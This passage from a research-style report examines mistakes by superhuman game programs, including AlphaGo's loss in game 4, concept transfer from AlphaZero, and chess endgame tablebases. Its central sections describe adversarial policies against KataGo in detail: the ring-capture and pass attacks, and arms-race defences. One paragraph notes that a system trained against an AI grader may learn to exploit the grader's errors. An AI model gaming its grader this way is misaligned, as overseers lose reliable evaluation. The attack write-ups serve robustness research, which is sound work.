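WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's tweets about AlphaGo's loss. He wrote that the mistake was at move 79, but that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and did not realise until move 87. He then clarified that by thinking and realising he meant only the output of the value network. *Human outsmarts AI*, a repost of the tweets at us-patent.info, gives the network's estimate at move 79 as around 70%.

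Losing from a position rated at 70% doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, because a program with accurate estimates should lose three in ten games from such positions. The case for a real error depends on whether AlphaGo had a better move. Three months later, at Leiden, Huang said that the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review with KataGo, found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. Both programs are related to the version that lost and could share a blind spot with it, but here their analysis fits the result of the game and the judgment of the people who watched it.

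Huang's slide listed two explanations, each with a question mark. The correct answer may have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. According to the notes, DeepMind mostly just trained the program further until the problem went away, so we can't tell from the fix which explanation was right.

A third factor was that AlphaGo hadn't expected the move. One participant in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalled an interview in which Hassabis put the program's probability for it at less than one in ten thousand, about the same as for AlphaGo's own move 37. If the search had divided its effort in proportion to the probabilities, 100,000 trials would have included fewer than ten of the wedge. So the program had little earlier analysis to reuse when Lee played it. But AlphaGo then had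 time to search the replies. Surprise can explain why its analysis started late, but one of Huang's explanations is also needed to account for its wrong reply.

The experts judged this game correctly, but hesitantly. ZME Science (2016) reported that the commentators saw several moves they would normally have called mistakes, but held back because AlphaGo had played very unusual moves before and won. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* also noted that earlier suspected mistakes had usually turned out to be merely unusual moves. Lee's three defeats had made the commentators more reluctant to object and therefore slower to recognize a real error, as Kasparov had been in his second game against Deep Blue.

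It is less clear that Lee's move was objectively good. *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) records, in posts from the day of the game, that two professionals commentating for the American Go Association could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. The Chinese champion Gu Li nevertheless called it divine, and one poster asked whether it was godlike or a brilliant bluff. If KataGo is right, best play would have kept Black ahead, and in that sense the move was a bluff. It was still not an error, because Lee was losing and chose the move that gave a fallible opponent the most difficult problem. The check that Deep Blue failed to give in 1997 would have had the same merit.

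### Bad moves from a losing program

After the estimate fell, AlphaGo began to play moves that even amateurs could see were bad. Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute. They either lost points or used up possibilities that might have been useful later. He attributes them to the way the search averages its results.

Suppose AlphaGo's chance of winning is 10%. If it makes an empty threat and Lee answers correctly, the chance falls to 8%. If Lee ignores the threat, it rises to 90%. Lee will certainly answer, but suppose the search spends 5% of its trials on replies that ignore the threat. The average result is then 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 90 = 12.1%. This is above 10%, so the threat looks like an improvement when it lowers the chance by two percentage points. Kierulf suggests assuming the opponent's best reply in such cases, which gives the correct 8%.

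A losing player has good reason to gamble, and for a program that counts only wins, losing by 30 points is no worse than losing narrowly. That can justify a risky invasion, which works if the opponent slips. It doesn't justify a threat that any competent player will answer, because the exchange leaves AlphaGo with fewer ways to win.

These moves are also better evidence against AlphaGo's efficiency than its mistake at move 79, which nobody had predicted. Anyone who had understood Kierulf's explanation could have predicted that AlphaGo would make pointless threats whenever it fell far behind, and could have improved its play by vetoing them. Even a weak amateur could have corrected this kind of error, although AlphaGo had just won three games against one of the world's best players. Outside observers rarely saw the error because AlphaGo was rarely behind.

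According to DW, Lee said AlphaGo had more difficulty playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. The evidence for the first claim was thin, since AlphaGo played Black only in games 2 and 4 and won one of them. His evidence for the second was the wedge he played in game 4. A DeepMind representative said in a statement after that game, quoted by beSUCCESS, that it was hard to say when and where holes in the program's knowledge would occur, or to find them from internal evaluations alone.

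After Huang's talk, someone in the audience asked how many more such holes there were. Correcting one position does not answer that question, because Go has far too many positions for anyone to check. DeepMind learned of this one because a great player happened to lead the program into it. Move 48 of game 5 may have exposed another. Redmond thought it looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Hassabis had the same first impression, but in his log he left open the possibility that it was an original idea that worked. AlphaGo's win in that game does not settle the question.

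### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

During the match Song Taegon, a Korean professional, said that players had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad. If experts can learn what a stronger program knows, they should mistake fewer of its good moves for errors. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi purely by playing against itself.

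*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 paper by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, showed that AlphaZero's network encodes many human chess concepts, although it was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge in the network beyond these concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a direction in the network's internal activity.

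They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means that the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. In each position the search produces a preferred continuation and some inferior ones. Let *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ be the network's internal activity at step *t* of the preferred and of an inferior continuation. The concept is the vector *v* that solves

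$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every } t$$

The method looks for the simplest direction along which the preferred plan scores higher at every step. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. For plans that work by preventing something, the method reverses the inequality.

This produced many candidate concepts, but many of them represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. They compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test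 for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's vector better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took a three-stage test. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

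| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack a knight, and retreated to the same central square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The detour looks like a waste of time, but the pawn move weakens the squares around Black's king, so four moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. A strong player can follow the reasoning once shown the moves, but few would have looked for it, because it begins with a detour and ends with giving up the queen. On this concept, the grandmaster's score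 rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

Of the 13 concepts tested, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that total 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, not seven times as the reported figures imply. A cruder check leaves out the ties. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more gains in ten concepts would occur about 5% of the time. The grandmasters probably did improve, but the evidence is modest, and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept.

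It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have learned only to look for odd moves, and their test had no control like the copy trained on random positions in the test of the early version of AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues think this explanation is less likely for players who search for hidden ideas for a living, but a control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have tested it. Because AlphaZero's own choices were the answer key, the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and a grandmaster who learned to copy one of its errors would have gained a point. AlphaZero is strong enough that this would seldom matter, but a stronger program could have checked the 103 answers. Outsiders can repeat only part of the work, since the puzzles are public but AlphaZero's code and games are not.

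### Concepts with no human counterpart

Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another learner could pick up, so their experiment cannot show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that people are unable to learn. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models might similarly rely on distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for foreign.

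A xeno-representation would be a distinction that people could not grasp even with help. Claiming that a machine has one is stronger than claiming that it has ideas people would not have thought of. Pierucci and colleagues separate the two, and by their account move 37 was only an unlikely idea, since experts could appreciate it once they had seen it. Lacking a word for a distinction does not put it beyond people's grasp either. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue and English does not, but English speakers can see the difference.

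Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that there could be more distinctions than descriptions. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could be put in a numbered list. The properties of an infinite set of internal states cannot all fit in such a list, so some of them have no description. The argument is valid but shows little about actual models. It applies equally to the states of the weather or of a human brain, and a real network has only finitely many states, so each of its properties has a description, even if an impossibly long one. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is about an idealised system, and that whether trained models use any such distinctions is an empirical question.

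They also argue that researchers could study a xeno-representation without understanding it, by finding it inside the model, recording when it is active, altering it and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. The equivalent in a game would be a move that wins more often than the alternatives for reasons nobody can state. An expert might always call it a mistake, but people could still show that it was good by playing the position out many times.

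People can also learn things they cannot put into words. Move 37 probably has no useful verbal explanation, because it rests on a preference for some positions over others that AlphaGo learned from a very large number of games. Professionals who train with programs can acquire some of that preference, as they acquired their older habits, and may then find such moves natural without being able to justify them. An expert's inability to explain a move is therefore poor evidence that people cannot learn the idea behind it.

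Better evidence would be a concept that quickly improves the play of an early version of AlphaZero but that grandmasters still cannot apply after months of work, even when they can test every alternative against the program. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed amount of time and no chance to play against AlphaZero, and tested each concept on about four puzzles. Performance fell on two concepts, which may have been because they were hard to learn or, just as plausibly, because the second set of puzzles was harder.

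## KataGo and the strategy that lets a strong amateur beat it

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Professionals play against it and use it to analyse their own games, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that a second program, trained to beat KataGo, won more than 97% of its games against it. The second program plays Go so badly that ordinary amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an amateur called Kellin Pelrine, studied its games and then used the same strategy to beat KataGo himself.

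The second program is an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to find and exploit the weaknesses of one system. Wang and colleagues call it the adversary and its target the victim.

### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

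The adversary wins by capturing a large group that has no such spaces. It starts by placing a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside, so the ring has enemy stones on both sides and its liberties start to run out. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. The adversary fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

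For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows that the estimate can stay high for many moves after the ring can no longer be saved. A spectator would be right to call KataGo's neglect of the ring a mistake, rather than assume that so strong a player must have a reason for it.

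Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts liberties by a shortcut. The network processes the board in layers, and in each layer a point receives information only from its neighbours, so to count the liberties of a long group the network has to pass partial totals from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round and include the same liberties several times. Suppose a ring has five liberties left and the network counts them three times. The adversary needs five moves to capture it, but KataGo plays as if the adversary needed 15.

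Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring. The network's activity was similar in both until layer 26, then diverged in a few places. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activity in the same places and in a similar way. The network therefore responds to whether the ring is closed, though this doesn't prove that it counts liberties twice.

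### Training an opponent for a single program

KataGo's training, most of it self-play, took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a graphics processor made for data centres. In self-play both sides have the same blind spots, so a mistake that neither side can exploit doesn't affect the result, and the network does not learn to avoid it.

Wang and colleagues changed this procedure by training the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and only on the adversary's own moves. The adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network, whereas a self-play program predicts its opponent's replies using its own. The adversary could therefore learn that KataGo would leave a ring undefended, and plan its moves accordingly.

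The adversary began with a random network, partly so that it would explore strange strategies rather than just become a better Go player. A random network loses every game against a strong program, so its first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, the researchers gave it a stronger opponent, either a later version or one with more search. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal parameters. During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player.

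The whole process took 2,223 V100 days, about 14% of what KataGo's training had used.

Researchers measure a program's search in visits, the number of positions it examines before it chooses a move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary, with 600 visits, won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

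More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where each move takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. With only 50 games, the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but a program that searches that many positions should almost never lose to a player at the adversary's level.

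At about the same time, a group at DeepMind used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this copy was at least as strong as a top-200 professional but may not have been superhuman, so their own result against a much stronger program mattered.

### Winning in a circle

Chess and Go ratings assume that strength is roughly a single quantity. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score

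$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

on average. Suppose that KataGo is 500 points above the best professional, who is 1,000 points above a typical amateur, who beats the adversary nine times in ten, which corresponds to another 380 points. (These figures are invented.) KataGo is then 1,880 points above the adversary, and the formula gives the adversary one win in about 50,000 games. In practice it won 97 out of 100.

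The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern deliberately. A new program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would show only that KataGo isn't perfect, which was already known. When a player who loses to amateurs beats KataGo, KataGo must be making a specific and serious error.

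The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never trained against either, and its search still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Gleave, McLean and colleagues point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that the best humans would struggle to win even 1% of games against such programs.

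Pelrine's games are the strongest evidence that the adversary had found a general strategy rather than a memorised sequence. He learned the method from its game records and played without a computer's help. On KGS, an online Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a professional to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with the same method. Anyone who knows the method can predict where these programs will go wrong, so the programs are not efficient relative to a well-informed amateur.

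Professionals and enthusiasts had studied KataGo's play for about three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Experts had missed it, probably because large rings of this kind rarely occur in ordinary games.

### The pass attack and the scoring rules

The ring strategy was the second the researchers found. The first took much less compute to train, 20.4 V100 days or 0.13% of what KataGo's training used, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

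A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones in KataGo's area. It then passed, and KataGo, which seemed to be far ahead, passed too and lost the game.

Human players would have agreed that KataGo had won, because it could easily have captured the adversary's scattered stones. But computer games usually need rules that a machine can apply, and under the rules in these games, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. Suppose the adversary owns a corner of 65 points and has five stones elsewhere, while KataGo has 50 stones spread over the other 296 points. If every empty region in that area touches both colours, none of them count for either player. The adversary then scores 70 points and KataGo scores 57.5, including 7.5 for playing White.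 KataGo would have won if it had kept playing and captured the five stones.

Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit, because it works only under computer scoring. Gleave and colleagues replied that nothing about how humans play is built into KataGo, so its safety under human rules was largely luck. KataGo had also trained mostly under computer scoring rules, and the researchers had configured it to use them.

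Whether the pass was a mistake depends on the goal. Under the rules in force, it was a real error because it turned a won game into a lost one. But human players settle disputed stones by agreement, and by that standard KataGo had won. The attack therefore shows that KataGo handled the end of the game badly under the rules it was using, but it shows almost nothing about how well KataGo understands the positions.

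It also looks more like a programming oversight than a deep weakness. Giving KataGo just eight visits of search cut the adversary's win rate to 15%, although a version that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of its games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was nearly as strong as the original. They trained a new adversary against it, and that adversary discovered the rings.

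KataGo has since changed how it handles passing. An option now makes the search examine both passing and playing on whenever a pass would end the game. It has been on by default for play and analysis since April 2025, according to the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). The notes do not mention the attack, but the option addresses the same kind of oversight.

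### Three attempts at a defence

No such simple rule exists for rings. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a player was carrying out the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

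Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two of their own.

The KataGo network of December 2023 had received more than twice as much training against rings as the one from May 2023, but a new adversary beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

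They also found an attack on the December network that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search. The error is strange because one of the network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids.

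Their second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took about a quarter as much compute as training KataGo. An adversary that hadn't taken part in the arms race won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection.

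All the adversaries in the arms race used rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. Each round seems to have taught KataGo to handle particular rings, not rings in general. A novice who has lost a ring once and knows why can usually recognise the next one, even in a different shape.

The third defence was a transformer network, the type used in most language models. If Wu is right, the weakness comes from having to pass information between neighbouring points, as a convolutional network does. A transformer lets every point exchange information with every other point in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer network from scratch. At 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits it lost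 78% of games to an adversary that was trained further against it. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

So convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never need to learn a correct method. Either type of network could keep a wrong way of counting liberties if the error almost never loses a training game. Their transformer was also fairly small and trained for only 563 V100 days, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

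The table shows the main results of the ring attacks. The adversary differs from one network to the next.

| Network attacked | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
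| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure of 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI. With the same amount of search, the May 2024 network did worse than its predecessor, although it had trained on more ring positions. The extra training probably didn't weaken it. A win rate depends on the adversary's strength as well as the victim's vulnerability, and the later adversary may have been better.

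Tseng and colleagues did find that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The attacker has the advantage because it can train against a finished network for as long as it likes. The researchers think faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually give KataGo enough examples to learn the general idea.

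### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve, but nobody appears to have published a test of the ring attack on its newest networks. Its October 2025 release includes an experimental feature, off by default, that is meant to help with blind spots in general. If a user explores a variation and KataGo finds a good move that it had overlooked, the feature makes KataGo more likely to find that move when the user returns to the earlier position.

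KataGo added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, and transformer networks followed later that year. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* credits them with significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But AI Sensei sells that analysis, and stronger play in ordinary positions is not evidence that a network can resist rings. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested is a reason to doubt that the new design alone will solve the problem.

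It is also unclear whether an amateur could still beat KataGo unaided. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand in March 2024, but it used only one visit. *Adversarial policies in Go* says that at higher visits the attack requires increasing precision and is hard for humans to learn. The games where he gave KataGo nine stones were against versions from before the defences took effect.

A match in July 2026 tested KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values at about 18 points. Before the match he had said it was currently impossible to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The press accounts describe solid territorial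 play and one big fight in the centre, and do not mention a ring.

Many experts had predicted that a single win would be a success for Shin, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) mentions analysts who thought he might need as many as six stones. They may have overestimated KataGo's lead. But three games are weak evidence, since a player with a 20% chance in each would still win at least two about one time in ten. Shin said he wasn't confident he could do it consistently. He also said KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. If he is right, a handicap match makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the program starts every game behind.

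### Whether KataGo is superhuman

KataGo still beat the best humans on average after Pelrine's wins, so in that sense it was superhuman throughout. The best player in the world now needs two extra stones to compete with it when he plays normally. Some people nonetheless concluded from Pelrine's wins that no Go program was really superhuman. The disagreement is about whether average strength is the right measure.

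Let *p* be the share of a program's games that are against a given opponent, and *w* its win rate against that opponent. Its average strength is

$$\sum_i p_i\,w_i$$

and its worst-case strength is the smallest *w*. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of games against ordinary opponents and 3% against opponents who know the ring strategy, and that one game in a thousand is against the latter. Its average is 99.8%. The weakness has almost no effect on the average, and KataGo's win rate in the worst case is 3%.

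People who defend the average point out that the attack took a lot of computation and a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on. Nobody can play millions of games against a professional who learns nothing from them, and perhaps any professional would lose to an opponent who could. It also seems odd to credit humanity with a strategy that a program discovered. These are fair points about the adversary's training, but they apply less well to Pelrine, who needed only a set of game records. Human players also use computers to prepare for one another, and their wins still count.

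Tseng and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal practice with a standard they call human robustness. It requires that no opponent can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. KataGo fails because it loses rings of stones to the adversary, while the amateurs who beat the adversary keep theirs. This failure is easy to judge because anyone can see that the ring has been captured.

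The average is a good guide only if the mix of opponents stays the same. A student who uses KataGo to review ordinary games is barely affected by its weakness with rings. If there were a large prize for beating KataGo, every entrant would learn the strategy, and KataGo would face almost no ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues worry about automated trading and self-driving cars for this reason. Gleave and colleagues add the case where one AI system grades another during training. The system being trained is rewarded for high grades, so it may learn to exploit the grader's errors much as the adversary learned to exploit KataGo's.

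### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain from a player's weaknesses, and it can be calculated without deciding whether any particular move was a mistake. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. This player breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 games in 100, loses 30 and draws the rest, so the player's exploitability is a net 10 wins per 100 games.

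In Go without draws, a perfect player who takes each colour equally often wins at least half of all games against anyone. Write *u*(*σ*, *π*) for the win rate of opponent *σ* against program *π*. The exploitability of *π* is then

$$\max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma,\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A player's exploitability is its best possible opponent's win rate minus one half, so it is zero for a perfect player and at most one half. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any opponent that someone finds gives a lower bound. If the opponent that beat KataGo played each colour equally often, its win rate of 97.3% means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 0.473.

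The adversary's win rate by itself is weaker evidence than it seems. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, someone who has memorised one win with each colour can beat it every time, so almost every imperfect program of this kind is close to maximally exploitable in principle. Programs differ in how much work it takes to find the weakness and how widely it applies. Researchers therefore report how much computation the adversary's training took alongside its win rate, and they check whether the adversary wins varied games and beats other programs.

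The restriction to legal moves also matters. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies programs that learned poker and other small games through self-play. Its adversary removes some of the program's available actions, and in one family of poker games this does 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as removing actions at random. The method shows which decisions a program depends on most, but no real poker opponent can take away the option to fold. Wang and colleagues similarly criticise another group's attack on KataGo because it added stones that KataGo would not have played.

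Cooperative tasks need another safeguard, because an adversary that aims only to lower the joint score can refuse to do its part, and then every partner scores zero. This happened in the coin-collecting game of *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). The paper therefore requires the adversary's behaviour to make sense with at least some possible partner. With that restriction, the adversaries still found weaknesses in fixed programs.

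Computation is a further limit, because training an adversary like Wang's takes thousands of processor-days. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs less computation. It trains nothing and searches directly for situations in which a fixed system does badly. Some errors can be identified immediately from the rules of the game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on networks that continue a chess game as a sequence of moves. One attack chooses whichever legal move makes an illegal reply most likely, and any chess program can check whether the network's reply was illegal.

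Finding a strategy that beats a program proves that it has a weakness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it has none. KataGo's May 2023 network looked safe when it won every game against the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won nearly half of its games. Showing that a program makes no errors requires comparing its moves with perfect play, which is known only for small boards and for positions with few pieces left.

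## Superhuman chess and Go programs tested against perfect play

When seven or fewer chess pieces remain, counting the kings, anyone can look up the result of perfect play in a database. People who argued about Deep Blue's king move or AlphaGo's move 37 had no such answer to check against. The databases contain correct play that looks senseless to experts, and people have used them to find mistakes by programs far stronger than any human.

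### Building a database backwards from checkmate

During a game, a chess program searches forwards from the position on the board. A program that builds a database starts from checkmate and works backwards, for one set of pieces at a time. Let *W*ᵢ be the positions with White to move in which White can force checkmate within *i* moves, and *B*ᵢ the positions with Black to move in which Black cannot escape this. Then

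$$B_i=\{\text{Black is checkmated, or can move but only into } W_i\}$$

$$W_{i+1}=\{\text{White has a move into } B_i\}$$

A program can find every position that White can win in a chess endgame by starting with the positions where Black is checkmated, then finding those where White can mate in one move. Next it adds the positions where every Black reply allows a mate in one, and so on until a round adds nothing new. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller 1996) describes a program that did this by taking moves back from positions it had already solved. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the databases for those smaller sets of pieces first.

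Once the list of White's wins is complete, the database holds a winning answer to every defence from any position on it. From any other position, Black can always answer White's move with one that keeps the position off the list, so White cannot force a win. The same procedure with the colours reversed finds Black's wins, and every remaining position is a draw.

The computation uses no judgment about what makes a good position at any stage. A programming error could still spoil the result, but a second program can check the finished table one position at a time. Independent computations have also agreed. Stiller mentions two that refuted the same 1851 assessment of two bishops against a knight.

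Endgame tablebases are limited by their size. Each of Stiller's six-piece sets had up to 6.2 billion positions. According to ChessBase (2022), the complete seven-piece collection takes up more than 18 terabytes in a compact format, and each extra piece has multiplied the size by over 100.

### A win that takes 243 moves

Stiller's longest win is with king, rook and knight against king and two knights. From one position, White needs 243 moves to force the safe capture of a knight if both sides play perfectly. White's knight stays on its starting square for the first 21 moves while the king moves down the board and back. The rook moves to an edge square on move 9, leaves it on move 13 and returns on move 32.

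Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, thought a grandmaster would do no better in such endings than someone who had learned chess the day before. This is surely an exaggeration, because a beginner would soon lose a piece to a simple fork. But the comparison is fair when it comes to understanding the plan, which Stiller also considered more or less impenetrable.

This is the clearest case of correct play that looks senseless. The rook takes 23 moves to get back to where it was, and anyone with the endgame database could prove to a doubting expert that those moves were not wasted. The evidence that AlphaGo's move 37 was sound is weaker, because it comes from a stronger program's evaluation and not from a proof.

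Under tournament rules, though, the position is a draw. The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and White cannot force a capture that quickly.

Databases have also overturned expert opinion on whole endings. With king, rook and bishop against king and two knights, White wins 96% of positions (including those where White can capture something at once) and needs up to 223 moves. Roycroft, a leading endgame expert, described the ending in 1972 as "known to be a draw", and most textbooks agreed. Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian player, had correctly claimed in the 1900s that the defence was hopeless, but Max Euwe, a former world champion, rejected this in 1940.

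The longest forced mates get longer as pieces are added. ChessBase gives 115 moves for five pieces, 262 for six and 549 for seven. With eight pieces and no pawns, the longest mate Marc Bourzutschky had found by 2022 took 584 moves.

### Mistakes as changes of result

With a database, a mistake has an exact definition that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Let *V* be the result of a position for the player making the move, if both sides play perfectly from there, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A move is a mistake if

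$$V(\text{after the move}) < V(\text{before the move})$$

If the goal is the best result against a perfect opponent, a move is a real error in this report's sense only when it worsens the result the player could get. A move that keeps a win is therefore correct even if it makes the win 100 moves longer. In a lost position no move can be a mistake, because the result cannot get any worse.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, applied the definition to Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers train by AlphaZero's method and that had passed AlphaZero's published strength by 2020. They examined three kinds of three-piece ending and six kinds of four-piece ending, kept the positions in which a mistake was possible, and had Leela choose one move in each.

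They compared a strong network with a weak one that had been updated only 60 times since starting from random play. They also varied the number of simulations (roughly the same as visits). Haque (2021), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the fuller counts. The table shows the mistakes in 4.7 million positions where each side has a king and a pawn.

| Simulations per move | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
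|---|---|---|
| None | 474,896 | 20,884 |
| 400 | 41,763 | 423 |
| 800 | 28,678 | 129 |
| 1,600 | 19,066 | 52 |

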